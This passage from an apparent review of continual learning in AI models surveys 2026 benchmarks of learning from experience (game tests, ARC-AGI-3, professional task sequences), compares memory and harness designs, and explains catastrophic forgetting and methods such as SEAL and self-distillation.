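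In July, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. Evidence of learning appeared in October, when Claude Opus 5.5, in one experimental setting, achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, a gain equal to almost a quarter of all objectives. Other frontier models gained between two and three. The models improved through notes and summaries, with no change to their weights. Epoch had stopped running longer tests of 18 playthroughs because they added little for earlier models, so it remains unclear how long a model like Opus 5.5 would keep improving.

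Epoch had also hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, to examine the benchmark in July. The auditor called it "extremely well constructed" as a game benchmark but thought that, as a test of continual learning, it held models back. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in the notes. The auditor suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and using the same compaction method for every model.

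Epoch declined all three suggestions. It wanted to know whether models would organize their notes without being made to, and whether they could handle compaction as it works in the products people use. The auditor's approach would better show what models can learn with good support, while Epoch's comes closer to testing how they learn on their own. Epoch accepts that models could probably learn more than its test shows.

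The auditor was right that the settings matter. Starting compaction when the context was nearly full, rather than at 250,000 tokens, lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, and raised Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. These effects are about as large as the gains most frontier models made from practice in October.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

EBR-bench tests one game in depth, while Li and colleagues' Learn2Play Bench, from October 2026, covers 20 short text games whose rules players have to discover. In Poisoner, for example, they work out a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts and rejects. Ten games stay the same from one attempt, or episode, to the next. The other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the underlying rule, so a player has to transfer what it learned. Players get ten episodes at each of the five hardest games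 and five at each of the rest. Every model goes through the whole series three times, with no memory of the previous series.

Li and colleagues convert scores to a scale on which 100 is the best known or estimated result for the game. They then report four measures:

- Max is the highest score in a series, averaged over the three series.
- Mean is the average score over all episodes.
- Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few.
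- Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

For T episodes with average scores y₁ to y_T, the learning gain is

$$LG = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad k = \min\left(3, \lfloor T/2 \rfloor\right)$$

The value of k is 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game. A player who scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60 has a Max of 60 and a Mean of 44. Its learning gain is 60 − 25 = 35, and its slope is 11 points per episode.

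The hardest five games together count as much as the other fifteen. In the table, models ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, unless another harness is named:

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
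| Best three people on each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Claude Opus 5.5 peaked about four points below the best people. Its learning gain was 1.4 points larger than theirs, but their slope was steeper, so which of them learned more depends on the measure. The difference in gain is also too small to mean much. When Li and colleagues ran Opus 5 with no memory of earlier episodes, so that it couldn't learn from them, its learning gain was −5.1. Only chance and differences between versions of a game could have produced that figure, and its size is several times the 1.4-point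 difference.

The runs without memory are more useful as evidence that the other gains are real. Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points without memory, compared with 17.1 in OpenCode.

### Which people to compare with

For the "best person" row in the table, Li and colleagues took the student with the highest peak in each game, out of 21 to 30 participants, so the row may combine 20 different people. The models' figures are averages over three series of attempts.

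Choosing the best players after seeing their scores raises the human score even if everyone is equally good. If 25 players had the same skill and luck alone made their scores vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, we would expect the top player to finish about 20 points above the average. Some students surely were better than others, so the 40-point gap between the best and the average isn't all luck, but the data don't show how much of it is. A fairer comparison would let a model play 25 times and keep its best series for each game, or choose the best students on some games and test them on others.

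Selection also affects learning gain, because a student who discovers a rule late and finishes with a high score is more likely to have the highest peak than one who never discovers it. The average gain across all participants was 10.4 points, less than half that of Opus 5.5. Every model in the OpenCode comparison except GPT-5 Mini had a higher peak and a larger gain than the average student.

The average student is also an imperfect comparison. The students received extra money only for the highest scores, and some may have lost interest. In Model Auditor, where players test an unfamiliar machine and predict its outputs, one of the two best students ran 40 tests in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. The students also couldn't use code, whereas Opus 5 wrote a program to work out the machine's rule and got full marks. So the best models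 learn these games better than a typical paid volunteer, but it's unclear whether they learn as well as a talented person who stays interested.

Li and colleagues also found differences in how people and models played when they compared the top three students with six versions of an Opus 5 agent on the games that stay the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between consecutive episodes was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and the agents 22%. This is weak evidence that people recover better, because the students' figure comes from only 39 drops and these students were chosen for their high scores.

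Some models were also worse than others at transferring what they had learned. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.23 points per episode in the changing games, compared with 4.90 when the same version of each game repeated. Opus 5 improved by 3.51 and 4.10 points, respectively. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. One GPT-5 Mini agent playing Poisoner decided to serve whichever dish came first on the menu, and kept doing so when the menu changed.

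### Full records or summaries

Li and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next with the same model. The simplest method puts the full record of earlier episodes into the context. Others have the model write down short lessons after each episode, extract step-by-step procedures from its successes, or revise its own instructions.

With Kimi K3, the full record had the largest learning gain, 16.9 points. Reflexion, which writes short lessons, gained 14.8, and the method that extracts procedures gained 4.8. With Opus 5, two methods that store lessons gained slightly more than the full record, and EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions, had a higher peak. Averaged over Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, the full record had the highest Mean, learning gain and slope, and Reflexion had the highest Max.

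A summary does the most harm when the model writes it too soon. In GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. An Opus 5 agent using EvoTest tried one combination of higher-level gems, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. Its later instructions included a rule against combining any gems of that level or the next. The agent scored 83 in each of the last three episodes. With the original record, it would have seen a single failure and might have tried another pair.

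Full records don't guarantee this. In OpenCode, where Opus 5 could look back at earlier feedback, it too concluded after a failed attempt that it should never combine its most valuable gems. It kept repeating a plan worth 426 points in a game where 791 is possible. Li and colleagues say that such cases illustrate a danger but don't prove that summarizing caused the overall difference in scores.

Full records also have to fit in the model's context. Several Learn2Play episodes fit, but models playing Earthborne Rangers need compaction several times in a single playthrough. In longer tasks, agents therefore have to select what to keep. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule in an agent's notes to the events behind it, so that the agent can check the evidence when the rule stops working.

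### Games that come without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, unlike in Learn2Play Bench, the player has to work out the aim of each game. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. The player also isn't told what the keys do or which shapes are objects. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

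The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

apart from a small, capped allowance for beating the human figure. If h is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Only actions in the game count, so the model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

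The human standard is again selective. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could include a game if at least two of them finished it, so the claim that people can solve every game means only that some people can solve each one. The value of h is the median among people who completed the level, which excludes everyone who failed.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below Opus 4.6's score.

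In July, OpenAI investigated why its models were scoring so low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

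The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results with both the standard harness and an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter on games that the public can't see, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

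In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed the adapter to do this. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Even under these stricter conditions, models had gone from almost no points to most of them within eight months.

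### Whether the adapter does the learning

The headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates how much the software around the model contributed to Astra's September result. Both scores come from the same model, and the adapter contains no advice about the games. It only keeps more of the model's earlier observations and reasoning.

A harness can do much more than that. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Its builders had developed it on a few public games, and it didn't help on all the others. The foundation originally refused to count results from special harnesses because a high score might have measured the engineers' understanding of the games.

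Engineering of this kind can raise scores a lot. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 contest with a score of 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. In June the team was leading with an entry that ARC Prize describes as a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The team built its entry for this one test, so its score is weaker evidence of what a general-purpose model would do in a new situation.

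The adapter is in some ways the fairer comparison with people. People at the foundation's testing centre remember why they made their last move without deciding to, whereas a model using the standard harness keeps only the reasoning it chooses to write down for its next turn. But lost reasoning can't fully explain Astra's low scores. Even with reasoning switched off, the adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so a fuller history of the game probably helped a great deal too.

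The gap does point to a weakness that matters for learning without help, because the standard harness tests whether a model can decide what will be useful to know later. In a short puzzle game, engineers can avoid this problem by saving nearly everything. They can't do that for a year of work, so either the model or a process its developer designed has to choose what to save. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gap suggests that it is still worse at choosing what to save than at reasoning. Other models may choose better. Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", also from November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness.

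Giving the model a searchable record of everything that happened may be a good compromise. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and built its own tools for each game. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, based its own harness on PRO-LONG's method of keeping the history in an outside log and retrieving only the relevant parts. It cites a finding that the method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialized harnesses with similar scores. The model still has to know what to look for, but the full record remains available if it chooses poorly.

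None of these setups tests whether a model would choose a goal of its own. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it measures because players have to find out what winning consists of. Astra is very good at discovering what an assigned goal requires, but that is a different ability from the one GPT-5 lacked when it kept making the same potion. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, and a player can get full marks without carrying anything over from one game to the next.

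## Tests of learning across sequences of professional tasks

In professional work, unlike in a newly invented game, a model can do well without learning anything on the job, because it already knows a lot about fields such as accounting and programming. To test for learning, several benchmarks from 2026 give an agent a series of related tasks in which something it can discover early, such as how a company records its prices, helps later. Most also run the same agent on the same tasks without memory of earlier ones. If the agent does better with memory, the difference must come from experience or chance. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

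Suppose two agents each answer four questions about an unfamiliar database. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, and answers found with fewer searches score higher.

| Agent | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with memory | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Strong, without memory | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Weak, with memory | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
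| Weak, without memory | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The strong agent scored higher in total but learned nothing. The weak agent gained 1.2 points from experience and had caught up by the fourth question. If its scores had risen only because the later questions were easier, the scores of the agent without memory would have risen too, and they didn't.

### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) uses this comparison in six areas of work. Agents answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews, fix 19 bugs in two Python projects, and forecast a furniture retailer's sales 12 times. They also play 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, use 90 scans to map which radio channels are in use, and estimate survival rates for a fictional disease from 20 sets of patient data. Two or three experts reviewed each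 task to check that it was realistic and that early discoveries would help later.

Some of an agent's discoveries go out of date. In the database, column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. After question 20, a new column holds the current electronics prices but the old column remains, so an agent that relies on its earlier notes will use outdated prices.

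To compare tasks with different scoring, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here r̄ is the average score with or without memory, and r_max is the highest possible average. The weak agent in the example gets (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 37.5%, and the strong one gets 0%. On the real database task, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.1 out of 40 with memory and 8.2 without, a gain of 43.6%.

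### Full histories compared with memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested several ways of carrying experience from one task to the next. The simplest keeps the full history of earlier tasks in the context as long as it fits. In another, the model writes and revises its own notes in a notepad. Mem0 extracts memories at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each task. The coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex compact the history when it grows long.

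Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard had these results on 25 November 2026:

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
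| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15 |

The reward column shows performance on a scale where 0% is the score of GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% is the maximum. Gain compares each system with itself. Some of these averages differ from those in the June paper, which reported a gain of 25.4% for the top system.

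Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true of reward, but less clearly of gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 has a larger gain than the full history on the leaderboard, and their gains were nearly equal in the paper, at 20.2% and 20.1%, with wide margins of error. Mem0 has a lower reward because it does worse without memory. The case against ACE is stronger, since ACE gained less than half as much as the full history and cost more than three times as much.

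The best method also depends on the job. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad made the best sales forecasts of any system, scoring 10.1 out of 12, compared with 4.3 without memory. In poker, the notepad reduced its winnings over 120 hands by almost two-thirds, from 317 big blinds (the game's basic bet) without memory to 115.

The newest model on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Later models may do better, since in July Epoch AI found no sign of learning from repeated play, but by October it found clear gains.

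Other research supports keeping a detailed record. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that knowledge about how to do a task deteriorates when a model keeps rewriting its notes. This happened in seven memory frameworks and with four models, and was not explained by a lack of storage or an overlong context. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests a coding agent on the histories of real software projects, also found it useful to preserve the full record of how earlier work was done. Memory helped the agent find the right place in a file and make precise edits, but when the histories contained more irrelevant material, the agent tended to fail more often at tasks it could do without memory. That experiment used only one agent and one model.

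Adding a memory system to an agent that already has one can lower its performance. *SCLATE* (September 2026) compared ten arrangements of harness and memory with ten models over 346 rounds of work. Every form of memory scored higher than no memory, but in 11 of 50 comparisons, an added memory system scored lower than the harness's built-in memory.

### Reacting to the last result and ignoring earlier ones

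Asawa and colleagues describe two common ways in which agents waste experience. One is to overreact to the latest result. An agent whose furniture sales forecasts scored 0.945 out of 1 decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It then predicted about 228 sales a year for the next five years. When its score slipped to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated them and predicted that annual sales would grow from 321 to 580. Growth rates in this task are constant, so the agent should have relied on several years of evidence instead of reversing its forecast because its score fell by 0.009.

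The other is to leave relevant knowledge unused. In the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but 28 of them depended on traits that the current study hadn't measured, such as family history. The agent had seen data on these traits in earlier studies, but it concluded that the groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the average for the current patients. It scored 0.005 on a task where the average maximum is 0.162.

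These failures reflect a conflict between what researchers call stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge. An agent loses what it knew if it changes its beliefs too easily, but can't adapt if it holds on to them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that storing experience in files doesn't remove this conflict. An agent that immediately saves everything adapts quickly, but soon has to search through duplicate and contradictory notes.

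Asawa and colleagues measured stability by how much memory helped on the first task after a change, such as a new poker opponent, before the agent had any feedback about the new situation. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad scored highest but adapted more slowly afterwards. GPT-5.4 with the full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same situation.

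In *AGENTCL* (June 2026), Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues show that the choice of tasks affects what a test can reveal about this trade-off. They designed sequences of coding, research and language tasks so that part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working would be useful again later. For example, an agent might write a function for one program and need it again three programs later. They compared these with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee that anything will be reusable.

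Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge on the deliberately connected tasks, but barely differed on the ordinary sequences. Gains were often small on the ordinary sequences and on separate tasks held back for testing, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A test made only of connected tasks will therefore overstate how useful memory would be in a job where earlier work is often irrelevant to the current task. A good memory system also has to recognize when earlier work is irrelevant.

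### An exam of connected assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) covers far more kinds of work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks for 89 occupational roles, in fields including accounting, law, healthcare and engineering. Each task has five assignments, or levels, and the agent has to pass each one to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, measures one of the bugs, adapts the fixes to the old design, and checks their security. It then writes a notice for customers that draws on the earlier results.

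The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness. Agents could keep notes and skills across all 120 tasks. In one trial, they had a single attempt at each level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed, but not the answer, and could revise its work once.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.2% of levels with one attempt and 47.7% with feedback and a revision. In the second trial, it completed 23.3% of whole tasks. The median improvement between trials across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

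These figures don't measure how much the agents learned from earlier assignments. A second attempt can succeed by luck, and feedback can help an agent repair one document without teaching it anything it will use again. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that its two trials test the effects of feedback and the extra attempt together. To measure how much retained knowledge helps, researchers would have to repeat the exam with agents whose memory they reset before each task.

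The low share of completed tasks isn't evidence of poor learning either. Suppose an agent learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached. It would complete all five levels of

$$0.75^5 \approx 23.7\%$$

of tasks, and would pass 45.8% of all levels, because levels it never reached count as failures. Both figures are close to those of Opus 5. The real agent might have learned a lot and needed it to cope with harder assignments, or it might have learned very little.

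The grading adds more uncertainty. A submission passes only if it meets every requirement on a checklist averaging about 27 items. An AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual items. If its errors were independent, it would agree with people on all 27 only about 42% of the time. Errors probably cluster in hard-to-judge items, so the real figure should be higher, but one grading error can still cause a perfect submission to fail and end the task.

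The exam gives clearer evidence that the harness matters. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the trial with feedback, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by 5.5 points between trials in one harness and got slightly worse in the other. Some of these differences may come from better tools or instructions in Hermes-Agent rather than better use of experience.

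### Whether research agents carry lessons forward

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues compared a copy of an agent that kept its conversation and files from earlier problems with a copy that started afresh each time, a comparison the exam lacks. Both copies worked through series of three to five related machine learning problems, such as forecasting traffic in different road networks. They had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose their best solution.

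The study measured the quality of the final solution and also how early good solutions appeared. For a problem with a time limit B, the measure of search efficiency is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \text{best}(t)\, dt$$

where best(t) is the highest score among the solutions that the agent has produced by time t. Suppose one agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after 3 minutes and another finds an equally good one after 15. If neither improves on it, the first has an efficiency of 0.8 × 27/30 = 0.72 and the second has 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. The difference is 32 points on a 100-point scale, though their final results are identical.

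These are the average differences between agents with and without memory:

| Model | Gain in efficiency | Gain in final result | Problems where memory gave a better final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 51.9% |

All five agents worked more efficiently with memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. Agents with memory led those without by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose efficiency gain varied between repeats by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain. Chance may therefore explain much of the smaller efficiency gains in the table.

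Most of the advantage came from a faster start. With memory, Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6 minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues corrected for the time and quality of the first solution, no agent still had an advantage. The agents with memory still had their old code, so they may have saved time by reusing it without understanding anything new about research.

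To test whether written lessons help on their own, the researchers wiped the agents' memory between energy forecasting problems. They then gave some agents summaries of earlier findings from related problems, gave others summaries from unrelated problems, and gave the rest none. Related summaries gave three of four models a better first solution than unrelated ones did, but made their search less efficient overall. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated summaries improved the final result about as much as related ones. Perhaps any summary reminded these models of good general practice, such as checking a forecast on recent data.

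Specific lessons could also mislead. In one case, detailed summaries kept Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of forecasting model. Other agents found a good solution early, then replaced it with one that looked better on the practice data but did worse on the hidden test.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

Agents usually benefit from experience in these tests, but much less than they could. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains of 100 linked subtasks each, found that working through tasks in sequence generally helped, though how much varied a lot between models and domains. In several of the studies, agents had the right information but didn't use it, so better storage alone won't be enough.

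The results differ on whether adding memory can do harm. Memory always improved performance in *SCLATE*, but it reduced performance in the poker games and in some of Shu and colleagues' sequences. This is most likely because the tasks differ. In *SCLATE*, rules from earlier sessions apply again later, so remembering them helps. In poker, a player who remembers how to beat one opponent may lose money to the next.

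It is also unclear whether stronger models learn more. Sonnet 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.7 in *Continual Learning Bench* and more than Opus 5 in the research experiment, even though the Opus models are more capable. Qin and colleagues suggest that a strong model has less room to improve because it does well from the start. That can't fully explain the result in *Continual Learning Bench*, which adjusts for how much each system could still improve, though the margins of error there overlap. But in the text games with hidden rules, the weakest model gained the least.

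### No people to compare with

None of these studies reports how much people learn from the same sequences. Snorkel AI is preparing human results for some tasks in *Continual Learning Bench*. Until those results appear, we can't tell from a gain of about 25% whether models learn worse than people on the job.

The maximum score is a poor substitute because even an excellent learner would fall well short of 100%. To get full marks in the database task, an agent would have to answer every question correctly without any exploratory searches, including the first question, when it knows nothing about the database. In poker, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who already knows each opponent's strategy. No learner could therefore gain all of the missing 75%.

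A fair human comparison would be expensive. People can't forget earlier questions, so measuring how they do without experience would take a new person for each of the 301 items in *Continual Learning Bench*, and more people to account for differences in skill. Researchers could save money by having a group of professionals work through each sequence and comparing them with newcomers to the sequence at only a few points.

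The sequences are also short. Patel's video editors took months to learn what he likes, while the agents in the research experiment worked on at most five half-hour problems. A person might learn slowly at first but keep improving long after an agent has stopped, and none of these tests lasts long enough to show it.

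## Attempts to make models store experience in their weights

The agents that answered database questions and played poker kept their experience as text, so they had to find and reread the right passage whenever they needed it. A person who has used a database for a month doesn't reread her notes before every query, and a model that stored experience in its weights (parameter-based continual learning) wouldn't have to either. The main difficulty with this approach has long been catastrophic forgetting.

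### Forgetting in a network with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Task A goes best when w = 1 and task B when w = 3, and the error on each is the squared distance from the ideal value:

$$E_A = (w - 1)^2, \qquad E_B = (w - 3)^2$$

Training on A sets w to 1, where the error on A is 0. Training on B then moves w to 3, because nothing in B's examples keeps w near 1. The error on A rises from 0 to 4, so the network has forgotten A.

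Engineers can add a penalty for moving w away from its old value. If the penalty has the same weight as the error on the new task, training minimizes (w − 3)² + (w − 1)² and settles at w = 2. The error is then 1 on each task, so the network has half learned B and half forgotten A. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, and training on an equal mix also ends at w = 2. No method can do better here, because no single value of w suits both tasks.

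A bigger network can learn B with less damage to A because it can spread the change over more weights. Suppose B can also use nine spare weights that A ignores, all starting at 0, and needs the ten weights to add up to 3. They add up to 1 at the start, so ordinary training adds 0.2 to each. That moves w only from 1 to 1.2, and the error on A is 0.2² = 0.04 instead of 4. If training changed only the spare weights, the error on A would stay at 0.

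Old learning can also make new learning harder, which is called loss of plasticity. Many networks contain units that output either w times their input or zero, whichever is larger. If training on A leaves such a unit with w = −1, it outputs zero for every positive input, and would still do so if w changed slightly. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, so it leaves this weight alone even if B needs w = 3. A network with many units stuck at zero has fewer weights that training can still change.

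### Whether forgetting is still the main problem

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks the field focused on the wrong problems. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he points out that developers train language models in stages on very different material. If each stage erased what the model learned in the one before, or left the network unable to learn, the final model would be useless.

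Lampinen gives much of the credit to size and pretraining. In wider networks, different tasks require changes that overlap less, as with the nine spare weights. Pretrained networks forget less than networks that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with size. Common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduce the loss of plasticity. In several studies, networks that had forgotten how to do a task still held much of the relevant information, and researchers could restore the skill fairly easily by retraining the final layers.

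He sees a larger gap in transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and it may deepen her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they don't learn a new field as efficiently as we might expect. A model can often pick up a task from its context, but there is no general method for carrying what it learned over to later work.

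The success of multi-stage training is good evidence that large models can absorb new material without severe loss of their existing abilities. But in that training, developers run a few long stages, choose the mixture of data and check the outcome. Learning on the job would require a long series of small updates on narrow material, and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten says that models start to lose general abilities under those conditions. Lampinen himself says that interference has decreased but not disappeared.

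### Study material that a model writes for itself

Students often remember a lecture better after rewriting it in their own words. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a model a similar way to study. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
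2. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list. It uses LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying several lists, the software trains the model to write more like the list that led to the best score.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, these were the shares of questions answered correctly without the passage:

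| Training material | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own list, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training the small model on the raw passages barely improved its answers to questions about them. After two rounds of practice at writing its own study material, the model learned at least as much from that material as from material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. It still got more than half the questions wrong, although it could understand the passages when they were in its context.

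SEAL also let a model with 1 billion weights choose how to train for visual puzzles, for instance by rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. After the model had practised making these choices, 29 of its 40 attempts led to a correct solution, compared with 8 of 40 before. Settings designed by people solved every puzzle, but this comparison favours people because the researchers had kept only puzzles that good settings could solve.

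The model decides little about its own training. People choose the passages, write the instruction to list implications, supply questions with correct answers, and build the tools for the puzzles. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) gave a model one more of these jobs, writing its own instructions for producing study material. When the model had a record of its past instructions, the new ones it wrote worked almost as well as the best ones written by people.

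Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the software has to train and test a whole model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 tests, which take four to six hours if run one after another. Zweiger and colleagues also updated a model on one passage after another and found that its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. Zweiger called fully deployed self-adapting models "still far off" in MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* (November 2025).

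### Teaching a model with its own context

A model that can't recall a fact from training may still use it well when it appears in the context. Self-distillation takes advantage of this. In the earlier example of the manager who wanted her agent to subtract returned goods from sales, the software would run the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has her correction in its context, while the student has only the request for a report. The student writes the report, and at every token the software compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. With enough practice, the student should subtract returns without the correction in its context.

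Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that this amounts to reinforcement learning in which the model supplies the reward. For the token y_t, the reward is

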